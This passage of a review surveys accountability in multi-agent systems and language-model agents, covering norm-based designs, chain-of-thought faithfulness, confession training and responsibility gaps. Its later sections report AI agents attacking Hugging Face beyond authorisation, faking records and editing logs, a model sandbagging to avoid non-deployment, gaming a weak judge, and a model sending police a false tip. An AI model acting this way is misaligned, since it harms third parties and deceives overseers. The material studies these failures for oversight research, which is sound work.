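A program can't check whether a report comes "in good time", so suppose the departments agree on a limit of 30 minutes from the transfer order. If a doctor orders a transfer at 14:00 and there is no report by 14:30, neurosciences can demand an explanation.

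The emergency department might reply that the upload system rejected its report. It would then have its own complaint against neurosciences, which authorised the upload and must answer if the emergency department can't use that authorisation. But the hospital's IT operator runs the software, and its only specific commitment in the design is to notify departments of transfer orders. Tracing this one failure reveals a missing requirement, which is a good reason to write down all the requirements.

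The emergency department might instead reply that its nurses had too many patients. The design empowers employees to decline work beyond their capacity, so a nurse who could have declined but didn't has a weaker excuse. If the hospital ignored a nurse's refusal, the nurse has a complaint against the hospital.

Nobody has tried these requirements in the hospital, and Chopra and Singh don't claim that they would prevent the problems. Unreported free beds look especially hard to prevent. Near the end of a shift, nurses sometimes didn't report one because a new patient meant an hour of tedious work. The design commits neurosciences to reporting free beds immediately, but a nurse who hides a bed also controls the information that would expose the breach. The hospital would need an independent way to observe empty beds.

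### Agreeing on the job before anyone can fail

Suppose a builder hires one worker to prepare a wall and another to paint it white for a fixed price. The first worker fills the holes with dark filler left over from another job, so the painter needs more paint than planned and can't finish at the agreed price. The first worker did prepare the wall, the painter never asked for a white surface, and the builder didn't coordinate them. It is hard to tell who should answer for the failure.

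Baldoni and colleagues use this example to argue that an organisation should settle such questions in advance. They set out five principles:

1. Everything for which agents may have to account takes place within one organisation.
2. An agent can join the organisation only by taking on a role in it.
3. The agent must know all the powers of the role before it takes it on.
4. The agent is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
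5. The agent can ask for what it needs to achieve a goal, and the organisation can accept or reject the request.

Under the fifth principle, the painter asks for a white wall. If the builder accepts, it adds this condition to the wall-preparer's job, and the wall-preparer has to accept it too. Using dark filler would then clearly breach an accepted goal.

ADOPT, a protocol by Baldoni and colleagues, implements the principles through commitments. First, an agent offers to take on a role and, once accepted, commits to using the role's powers when the organisation needs them. The organisation can't inspect the agent's code, so it relies on this commitment and holds the agent accountable if it turns out to lack the ability. The two then negotiate over a goal, with the organisation committing to supply what the agent needs and the agent committing to achieve the goal if those needs are met. Baldoni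 and colleagues report that a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a protocol, can verify that the organisation never assigns a goal that the agent hasn't accepted.

This makes it easy to find the accountable party, but the result can be harsh. An agent that asks for too little and then finds the goal impossible is accountable, because by naming its conditions it declared that it could succeed. It is also accountable for any goals that other agents can't achieve because they depended on its work. Since robot S1 accepted its delivery without asking for a fresh map, it would be accountable for the delay under these principles, even though it obeyed every norm and the operator reasonably penalised nobody. Cautious agents would therefore learn to ask for everything they could conceivably need.

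### Accounts that pass up a tree of tasks

The agent that has to give an account often didn't do the work. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in multi-agent organizations*, deal with this by specifying how accounts travel between agents. They begin with an accountability agreement, which has four parts:

```
agreement( x, y, r, u )

x   the account-giver
y   the account-taker
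r   the condition under which y may ask
u   the task that the account is about
```

The agreement is inactive until r occurs. It then becomes ready, and y may ask x for an account. If y asks, the agreement becomes engaged and x is obliged to provide one. Afterwards the agreement returns to ready, so y may ask again. This resembles the 2018 answerability obligation, but it requires the account to be about a task instead of defining a language for questions.

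An agreement alone doesn't ensure that x knows anything about u. In their example, a customer orders bread from Harold's bakery and may ask him about the whole process. Harold does none of the work himself:

```
Harold answers to the customer for the whole process
 ├─ knead the dough     Mike
 ├─ heat the oven       Bart
 ├─ bake the bread      Bart
 └─ sell the bread      Sheila
```

Harold therefore needs agreements with his employees. If the customer asks about the baking, Harold asks Bart, who is responsible for it, and passes on his account. If the customer asks about the whole process, Harold combines the accounts of its parts. Under Baldoni and colleagues' definition of accountability, every branch of the tree must end with an agent responsible for the task there. They prove that a chain of agreements then connects every part of the process to the person at the top.

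They call the resulting accounts sound, but the proof shows only that an account of the baking can come from the agent that did it. It doesn't guarantee that Bart will tell the truth or that Harold will pass on Bart's answer unchanged.

Each agreement also has at least one account template, which specifies what an account must contain. Suppose two truck drivers, Alice and Bob, are delivering goods to the same site. If Alice runs late, Bob may ask her for an account, and the template requires a reason for the delay and a list of the roads affected. Bob's program can use the list immediately to choose another route.

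### When an account triggers recovery

Baldoni and colleagues care less about blame than about keeping the organisation working. They point out that a sanction is of little use when an agent has done its best but failed for reasons outside its control. Giving an account of the failure to someone who can deal with it is more useful.

To define a failure, they write the process as a formula and update it after each event. The symbol ∧ means that both tasks must happen in either order, and a dot means that the first must come before the second. The result after each event is the work that remains. It becomes ⊤ when the process has succeeded and 0 when it can no longer succeed:

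```
At the start:              (knead ∧ heatOven) · bake · sell
After knead:               heatOven · bake · sell
After heatOven:            bake · sell
After baking fails:        0
```

An account is a sequence of events relevant to the process. The sequence "knead, heatOven, baking fails" is an account of a failure because it reduces the formula to 0.

The designer can add a recovery to the process as an alternative. Suppose that Harold can buy loaves from another bakery. With ∨ meaning "or", the new process is:

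```
   (knead ∧ heatOven) · bake · sell
∨  knead · heatOven · bakingFails · buyLoaves
```

After the same three events, the first line is 0, but buyLoaves remains on the second, so the process can still end properly. Harold can take this step because he receives Bart's account through the chain of agreements. The recovery may also fail, and then the designer needs a recovery for that failure. Baldoni and colleagues accept that designers have to stop adding recoveries at some point.

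An extension of JaCaMo adds accountability agreements to the platform, which combines BDI agents written in Jason with a shared environment and an explicit organisation. The organisation divides its overall goal into smaller goals, groups these into missions and assigns the missions to roles. An agent that takes on a role commits to that role's missions. The extension translates each accountability agreement into norms, which create permissions and obligations while the system runs.

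If Bart's baking fails, the program works as follows:

1. Bart marks the goal as failed, which agents in standard JaCaMo can't do.
2. The organisation obliges Bart to account for the failure, without waiting for anyone to ask.
3. Bart's program fills in the template and publishes the account.
4. The organisation obliges Harold to deal with the failure, and he uses the account to choose how.

Baldoni and colleagues provide code patterns for these steps and illustrate them with sample scenarios. The scenarios show how to program such agents but don't measure how much better an organisation performs with them.

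In the earthquake scenario, this design could have helped the wounded. The operator sent the delivery drone only after noticing that S1 was late and questioning it. An agreement about delays would have made S1 report the obstacle as soon as it was blocked, and the drone could have left hours earlier.

### What norms leave out

The same design would probably not have revealed the flaw in the mapping norm, because a template for delays would have included a question to S1 about that norm only if the designer had already suspected a problem with it.

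Cranefield and Oren make a similar objection. They agree that norms and commitments matter for accountability but think these capture only part of it. They regard the work of Baldoni and colleagues as a practical way to implement the information phase when agents are fairly similar, share a view of the task and can settle the matter with a single account listing what happened. Cranefield and Oren are interested in open systems, where agents belong to different organisations, have different goals and may not have agreed on a protocol beforehand. These agents may disagree about the facts, the plans and the norms themselves, so they need a debate with no fixed length.

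Supporters of norm-based design can reasonably reply that Chopra and Singh's method doesn't require similar agents. The hospital departments have conflicting priorities, and the requirements leave each free to reason as it likes. ADOPT is likewise designed for organisations that can't see an agent's code. In both cases, though, the parties must first join the same organisation and accept its terms, and agents acting for two strangers may not have done so.

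An agreement also doesn't limit the account-taker to one question, since the agreement returns to the ready state after each account. But asking again under the same template produces the same kind of answer. A designer could add norms for the debate, such as a duty to answer each challenge within an hour or to support each disputed fact with a log entry. Those norms would give the account-taker a right to a reply, but they could not give the agent the ability it would need to understand and answer an objection it had never met.

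Chopra and Singh largely accept this division of labour. They say the capabilities in the 2018 paper are useful for agents that must respond to accountability requirements. Norms can determine who owes an account to whom, while the agent's own reasoning determines how good the account is. Cranefield and Oren also think some aims are hard to express as norms. Their example is transparency, which is so abstract that they would treat it as a goal for designers.

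A template is often better than a debate for failures that people can foresee. It is quick, another program can read it, and the agent can't hide the answer among irrelevant details. An organisation could use templates for blocked roads and broken ovens, and open a debate when the same failure recurs or the standard remedy doesn't work.

### Choosing norms by the values behind them

So far the norms have come from a designer or an operator, but the people who live with them may want different ones. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) propose in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* that these people negotiate. Each offer is a complete specification of the system, including its norms. The other party considers how well the offer serves its values, then accepts it, rejects it or makes a counteroffer. The idea draws on interest-based negotiation, in which satisfying the goals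 behind people's demands is better than satisfying the demands themselves.

Suppose a hospital wants doctors to see every patient's full record in an emergency, and a patients' group wants them to see nothing without consent. These demands conflict, but a norm that lets doctors see only allergies and current medicines might satisfy the values behind them, safety and privacy.

*NOVA* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) presents a negotiating agent for such cases. The agent represents each side's requirements as values, such as patient safety, privacy and national security, and uses a set of rules to revise the norms in its offers. In an experiment, people negotiated over norms with this agent or with one that used a simpler strategy. The *NOVA* agent reached better agreements and did so faster. In some settings, people also found it more collaborative and transparent. The experiment tested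 only the negotiation, so it remains unclear whether the agreed norms would work well once agents had to follow them.

Even well-chosen norms can stop matching the values of a system's members as people join, leave or change their minds. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium as a state in which a system's norms align with its members' values. People and their agents can then follow the norms without acting against their values.

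Their examples show why it isn't enough to count violations:

| What has come apart | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and their own values | Someone gets vaccinated despite religious objections |
| A person's values and the values of those around them | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
| A norm and the society's values | A vaccination rule stays in force after the pandemic ends |
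| A norm and what people do | Most passengers ignore a strict rule on masks |

A count of violations would include only the passengers, because the vaccinated person complies with the rule, as do people who keep obeying an outdated rule for fear of the sanction. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want measures that distinguish compliance out of fear from compliance out of conviction and show how a mismatch develops over time.

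A mismatch can be reduced through norm revision, in which the organisation changes its rules, or value reflection, in which a person or their agent reconsiders which values matter most. During value reflection, the agent may ask the person for help. Ajmeri and colleagues also expect tipping points. People might suddenly abandon a norm once they lose confidence that the organisation protects something they care about, or a successful norm might permanently change their values.

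Value reflection needs safeguards, because an organisation that could measure the mismatch might find it easier to persuade people to accept a bad norm than to change it. Ajmeri and colleagues address this risk by noting that a system can work well when it is only near equilibrium, and that some disobedience may be desirable. They also want changes in an agent's values to be auditable.

One of their suggestions is that an agent could deliberately break a norm in a low-risk way to promote a value, and give its justification, which would make disobedience a source of evidence. S1 might request a mapping flight with a two-hour-old map and explain that the ground had just moved. The operator would then learn about the bad threshold without anyone suffering. But the agent shouldn't be the only judge of what counts as low risk. The whole proposal is a research agenda, and no measure or tipping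 point has been tested yet.

### Learning agents and language models

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward, instead of consulting norms that a programmer has stored. Designers can penalise it for breaking a norm, but they can't easily tell what it has learned from the penalty.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines the two approaches in a design called π-NoCCHIO. A learning agent works under advisers that represent stakeholders and argue about which norms apply in the current situation. These stakeholders might include the user, the manufacturer and the police. A separate component judges the agent's conduct from these arguments, and the agent learns from both the verdict and its ordinary reward. A person can therefore inspect the reasons for finding a violation, although the learned behaviour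 itself stays opaque. The advisers need explicit arguments, which people often have to write by hand, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts arguments from data.

While developing the system, Alcaraz noticed what the thesis calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to exploit the norms. Suppose delivery robots may use the bus lane only when their batteries are nearly empty. A robot that gets a larger reward for fast deliveries might learn to run its battery down before rush hour. It would never break the norm, because its battery would always be nearly empty when it entered the lane.

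A monitor that checks only for violations would find nothing wrong. It is hard to tell this robot from one whose battery is low for an ordinary reason. Alcaraz's test cases vary, for example, whether the agent itself or something else makes the norm stop applying, and whether a second goal would have led the agent into that situation anyway. The thesis proposes ways to reduce the problem in reinforcement learning. In an accountability dialogue, the operator could ask the robot why it hadn't charged overnight. A learned policy may have no stored reason, so the operator might have to test whether the robot still lets its battery run down when the bus lane is closed.

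Dignum and Dignum compare current language-model agents with older multiagent research, and list norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled" in the former. They doubt developers' common assumption that the model has absorbed social rules from its training data, partly because the data come mainly from Western societies. Justified violations are also rare and varied, so a model has few examples from which to learn when breaking a rule is acceptable. Dignum and Dignum add that the restrictions developers impose by hand work unevenly, for example when ChatGPT refused to tell them a joke about fat people but told one about tall people.

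One proposal is to start with a traditional agent and use language models for particular parts of its work. In the example given, a language-model agent has to arrange a meeting with someone who turns out to be busy, so it books a meeting with a different person who is free. If a traditional agent held the goal and the language model handled the practical steps, the traditional agent could check the name on the booking and reject it.

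The argument rests on examples, and one joke is weak evidence about models that developers update often. "Not modeled" is also too broad now, because some systems already impose explicit norms from outside the model, as Nian and colleagues' policy checker does. But these systems block forbidden actions, so the agent cannot break a rule for a good reason and answer for it later. Blocking is sensible while nobody can rely on the agent's judgment, but it removes the freedom that Chopra and Singh consider essential.

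The parts of a norm-based design that lie between agents should carry over most easily to language models, because an accountability agreement doesn't depend on how the account-giver works inside. A language model could take Bart's place in the bakery, receive the obligation to explain a failed batch and fill in the template. But Bart's Jason program would fill it in from stored beliefs, while a language model would generate text that could meet every requirement of the template and still be false.

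The table matches the five requirements from 2018 with what norm-based designs can contribute:

| Requirement | What supports it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation-aware | Explicit norms that name both parties, and roles and goals that agents accept in advance | A way to recognise expectations that nobody has written down |
| Answerable | Accountability agreements, account templates and chains that lead to the responsible agent | Answers to questions the designer didn't foresee, and a check that accounts are true |
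| Argumentative | The right to ask again, and norms that could require a reply to each challenge | The ability to understand and answer a new objection to a belief, plan or norm |
| Meta-cognitive | Recovery tasks after a failure, and revision of norms by the organisation | A way for the agent to change its own plans and reasoning so that the failure doesn't recur |
| Value-aware | Negotiation over norms on the basis of values, and proposed measures of mismatch | Tested measures, and a fair way to decide whether the norm or someone's values should change |

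## Do language-model agents give true accounts of what they did?

A BDI agent can explain an action by looking up the stored beliefs that led to it, but a language model stores no such beliefs. It chooses an action through a large calculation over the text in its prompt. When someone asks why it acted, a second calculation produces a reply that suits the question. The reply may be true, but nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the action.

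Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model reads its own reasoning and may act on it. But something in the prompt can influence the model without appearing in the reasoning. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer.

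### Planting a reason and looking for it

Nobody can read a model's real reasons directly, so researchers give it a reason they know about. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign of candour. A model rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

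Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's acknowledgement rate better than model size did.

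Newer models can therefore do much better than the two in the 2025 study, but the rates depend on the grading method and the type of hint. Young had earlier applied three automatic grading methods to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In another experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

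People who see only the final answer learn far less. In a simple keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. They may just be keeping the answer short, but either way the user doesn't find out about the hint.

### Influences that arrive through a tool

Hint tests usually put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from emails, files and searches. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes a difference in 15 open-weight models, several from 2026.

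In one of their scenarios, the model gives its view on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and also receives evidence of the user's politics. This evidence appears in the user's message or in a tool call result, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as Slack messages or browsing history, from which the model has to infer the user's preference. The researchers then checked whether the answer sided with the user and whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor it.

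All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the evidence came from a tool result rather than a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The first gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

Gema and colleagues also calculate how often a model follows a preference without recording it:

```
unrecorded  =  share of answers that follow the preference
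               × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)
```

If half of an agent's answers follow the preference and its reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, an owner who relied on the reasoning would miss the influence in 30% of all cases (0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3).

Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to record. On average, only 43 to 58% of answers took the user's side, and there were two possible sides. If models ignored more of the evidence from tools, that could explain part of the gap.

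Asking models to be more open helped only a little. Telling them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models, but in some cases this was because they became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

Neither study covers the leading closed models of 2026, whose developers don't release the weights.

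### Training a model to confess

An alternative is to train the model to give an honest account separately from its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, the software can ask it for a "confession", which has three parts:

- the instructions and aims that the answer should have met;
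- whether it met each one, with evidence;
- anything that was uncertain or required a difficult judgment.

During training, a second model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it earned by cheating and gets more for admitting it. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers asked for confessions in about a quarter of the training.

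The second model can misjudge whether the answer broke a rule, so a false account from the first could succeed. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will usually be the better strategy. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while a cheat passes 50% of the time. Cheating is then the better strategy for the task. But if denying the cheat also works 50% of the time and admitting it with evidence works 90% of the time, the better strategy afterwards is to confess. They expect admissions to succeed more often because it is easier to check one admitted fault than to search an answer for every possible fault.

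An experiment supports this. A model had to write a letter that alternated sentences of 12 and 18 words, and a weak judge checked the result. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

OpenAI reports that, in tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Anyone relying on the model's account needs to know what share of its violations it concealed, which also depends on how often it broke instructions. In 1,000 answers, 4.4% is 44 unconfessed violations. That is 5.5% of violations if the model broke instructions 800 times, but 22% if it did so 200 times.

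OpenAI found that most misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake, so an honest agent can still give a false account.

The follow-up by Barak and colleagues shows another weakness. In one test, a notice stated that the model's developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and in some runs the model gave wrong answers on purpose. After confession training, it did worse on this test, at least by the researchers' measure. In most of the misses, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the threshold, the motive an account-taker would most want to know.

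They also note that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out what people don't think to ask about. The operator in the earthquake scenario had the same problem with S1, which mentioned mapping flights only when asked.

Using confessions in an accountability process would also change the model's incentives. The training works because the model isn't penalised for admitting something, but an account-taker may respond to an admission by imposing a sanction or having the model retrained. If developers began to penalise admissions, models could learn to confess less. An organisation could avoid this by keeping confessions out of the training signal for the main answer and using them only to decide what to investigate. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and has not trained confessions at large scale.

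### What a model can report about itself

A model that writes a confession can draw on the internal calculations behind its answer as well as the text it wrote. Barak and colleagues think this may give it some insight that an outside reader lacks. They suggest testing this by comparing the model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about a different model's answers. If both were equally accurate, the model would probably be relying on the text alone, which an outside reader could also use.

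Confidence is one internal state that researchers can check, by comparing it with whether the answer was right. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), models' stated confidence was more useful on some tests than on others. On medical questions, Gemini's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.751 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it improved by only 0.002 on a score the researchers had computed from the model's reasoning, so asking the model added almost no information.

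Claude's stated confidence improved the equivalent score by 0.112 on a broad academic test, but by only 0.006 on graduate-level science questions. When the researchers asked repeatedly about the same question, Claude's confidence ratings varied about six times as much on the science questions as on the academic test. Anyone who asks an agent how sure it was should ask several times and trust the answer less if it keeps changing.

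Even a model that judges its confidence well may not know what caused its answer. A student can correctly feel unsure about an exam question without realising that a classmate's remark influenced their choice.

### Reconstructing conduct and motive after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) tries to establish what happened and why. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI published its own report, whose claims METR did not check.

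The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

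With these records they could work out who did what and in roughly what order. They also had good evidence that agents knew the attack was wrong. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

To study motive, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, and label every reason each one gave:

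| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that would score their work | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

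The scorer mattered because many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. This helps in choosing a remedy because it points to a flaw in the test as well as in the agents.

The table is weaker evidence about what made any particular agent join. The counts add up to 367, or nearly four reasons per agent, and the hint experiments show that the reasoning may omit a real influence. The main finding is more credible because the agents' messages and actions also concerned the scorer. The agents also seem not to have expected the scorer to read their reasoning, so they had less incentive to make it look good.

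The agents expected the scorer to read the record of their actions, and many tried to falsify it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions or results that an agent had faked. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out better fakes. Some agents also edited logs they could access, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. An agent that expects to answer for its conduct may keep better records, as Cranefield and Oren hope, but it may also tamper with them.

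The investigators could not ask the main model about puzzling decisions or rerun it under other conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse. METR wants future investigators to answer both questions and accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

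### Ways to check an account

The simplest check is to compare the account with a log that the agent can't alter. If an agent reports that it emailed a client at 10:00 because the matter was urgent, the mail server's log can confirm the email and the time, but not the reason.

The reasons an agent gives need a different test. A BDI agent can answer the "what if" questions that Cranefield and Oren call for by rerunning its plans with one belief or norm changed. A language model asked what it would have done may just write another plausible reply, so it is better to change the condition and rerun the agent.

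Suppose a purchasing agent rejects a supplier and says the price was too high. Its owner suspects it was really influenced by a note in its memory about an old quarrel. The owner reruns the decision 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the agent rejects the supplier 45 times with the note and 10 times without, the note strongly influences the decision, and the agent's account left it out. This doesn't prove that the note caused the original rejection, since the agent sometimes rejects the supplier without it, but it identifies an influence the owner can fix.

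To make this possible, the organisation has to keep the same version of the model, the full prompt and the results of every tool call. It should also replace the real tools with simulated ones, so that a rerun doesn't send the emails again. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, the organisation has good reason to lock the model away, but investigators need a secure way to run it.

A second model can read far more of the record than a person, and METR says its investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI agents. However, these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had written a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the agent reviewing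 the case didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another reviewer then said the first might have overstated the problem.

The reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the attackers, so METR couldn't rule out that the reviewers were covering for other agents. Using a model from another developer would reduce this risk. An organisation could also require reviewers to quote the record for each finding.

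Reviewers can't find an influence that left no sign in the record. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for model answers that followed a user's preference. Seeing the chain of thought measurably helped it when the preference came in the user's message, but not when it came from tools. Preferences from tools appeared less often in the models' reasoning.

A second model could also question the agent, for example by asking for the same explanation in separate sessions. Contradictions would show that at least one answer was wrong, but agreement would not prove the answers right, because a model can produce the same plausible but false story every time.

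### Language models as advisers on accounts and remedies

Cranefield and Oren suggest that language models could also advise on the debate, the judgment and the choice of remedy. They think that in complex cases these phases are closer to creative work than to a search for the best solution. Models are trained on many examples of people holding one another to account, so they may generate questions or remedies that an operator would miss. Cranefield and Oren present this as an idea for researchers to evaluate, and warn that models may generate fabricated information.

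METR's investigation tested part of this idea in practice. Its AI agents were useful for finding evidence but unreliable at judging it, though they weren't asked to choose remedies. In Du and Chen's experiments with simulated accidents, the language models always blamed someone, even when nobody was at fault, which is another reason to be cautious about their judgment.

Using a model to suggest questions is safer than using it to reach verdicts, because a mistake wastes a few minutes rather than risking a penalty for the wrong party. Researchers could test this use with the earthquake scenario by giving a model the operator's plan to postpone the drones' maintenance and checking whether it advises asking a technician first. They should also include sound plans, because a model that always recommended a consultation would pass the first test but add to the bureaucracy that Cranefield and Oren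 want to avoid.

### Which questions an agent can answer

Language-model agents are most reliable on questions whose answers someone else can check:

| Question | How far to trust the agent's answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do? | Reliable once it matches an independent log | Compare the two |
| Did you break an instruction? | An admission is useful, especially from a model trained to confess. A denial is weaker evidence | Check the result against the instruction |
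| How sure were you? | Depends on the model and the subject | Compare past confidence with past results |
| Why did you do it? | A lead to follow up, often incomplete | Remove the supposed reason and rerun |
| What would you have done otherwise? | A prediction | Change the condition and rerun |
| Is there anything else I should know? | Silence shows little | Search the full record |

Suppose S1 ran on a language model and told the operator that it hadn't requested a mapping flight because its map was only two hours old. The operator could confirm from the log that the map was two hours old and that S1 made no request. To test the stated reason, the operator could rerun the decision with a 30-hour-old map. If S1 still didn't request a flight, the operator would have to look for another explanation before changing the norm.

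## Who answers when an agent fails, the agent or the people behind it?

The owner of a purchasing agent can rerun its decision and discover that an old note led it to reject a supplier. But the supplier has still lost the contract, and someone has to apologise, perhaps pay compensation, and prevent a repeat. The owner or the company that built the agent could be responsible for this. Researchers disagree about whether the agent itself could be responsible for any of it.

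### The principal answers

Ajmeri, Singh and colleagues treat a principal and its agent as a pair. The agent provides the automation, and the principal is accountable for whatever the pair does. They add, without arguing for it, that a more autonomous agent makes its principal more accountable. One argument for this is that a manager who lets an agent pay suppliers unsupervised has made one large decision, to trust it, and every later payment depends on that decision.

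Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. AI systems currently have no legal capacity to be accountable, and he warns that calling them fully autonomous would give people an excuse to shift responsibility onto them. He divides the duty between the developer, which must supply a system people can control, and the organisation that deploys it, which must oversee the system, override it when it is wrong and report malfunctions.

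One of his examples is Robodebt, which the Australian government introduced in 2016 to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The system compared recipients' records with their annual tax assessments and often miscalculated, but the government relied on the results without having anyone check them. People received a debt unless they could prove the system wrong, even though they were the ones owed an explanation. In 2019 the Federal Court ruled the system unlawful, and the government had to return the money.

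This approach can be harsh on a small deployer. Suppose a florist uses a large company's agent to answer customers, and an update makes the agent promise refunds that the florist can't afford. The florist chose the agent but couldn't foresee or reverse the update. Customers can reasonably expect an account from the florist, but the florist should be able to demand one from the developer.

### When nobody could have predicted the failure

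Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines weaken the case for blaming anyone. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning follows rules that no programmer wrote, so in his view neither its maker nor its operator has enough control to be blamed. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

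Matthias holds that an agent's autonomy reduces its principal's control, and with it the principal's responsibility, which conflicts with the idea that autonomy makes a principal more accountable.

A recent incident shows how such a gap might arise in law. In July 2026, during an automated test, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly rule out forms. Pennsylvania law makes it an offence for "a person" to knowingly give police a false report. The model isn't a person in law, and Anthropic discovered the incident only in late September, so there may be nobody who both sent the tip and knew it was false. Anthropic still had to explain itself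 to the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are several gaps with different causes:

- *Culpability*: someone suffers harm, but nobody meets the conditions for blame.
- *Moral accountability*: people can't explain to one another what they did with the help of a system they don't understand.
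- *Public accountability*: citizens can't get an explanation of an official decision.
- *Active responsibility*: the people who build and use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or don't act on it.

An agent that records its reasons and answers questions can help with moral and public accountability, because it gives people accurate information to pass on. Naming the responsible people in advance can help with active responsibility, but neither measure makes anyone culpable for a failure that was no one's fault.

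Matthias's argument is weaker when the general kind of harm is predictable. The owner of a badly trained dog can't know whom it will bite, but can foresee that it may bite someone. Loris Degioanni, chief technology officer of the security company Sysdig, says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that people give an agent its tasks, credentials and tools, and set its limits. An account-taker can ask whether those choices were reasonable even if nobody foresaw the action that followed.

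A gap in culpability remains when an agent causes harm even though its developer carefully tested and limited it. The law could make the developer pay compensation without treating the developer as blameworthy.

### Agents that take part

Cranefield and Oren want agents to give accounts and demand them. This doesn't have to replace human responsibility. In their earthquake scenario, both the robots and their human operator have to answer for what they did.

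Robot S1 could therefore explain why it didn't request a mapping flight, while the relief organisation pays for the harm. It is still disputed whether a party that can explain itself but bears none of the consequences is accountable.

Cranefield and Oren describe two philosophical views of moral responsibility. The first holds that a person is responsible if it is appropriate to react to them with attitudes such as resentment. It makes little sense to resent S1. The second holds that a person is responsible for an action if it reflects their capacity for evaluative judgment, so that others may ask them to justify it. S1 can at least cite the norms and priorities behind its choice of route, though philosophers could disagree about whether applying them amounts to judgment.

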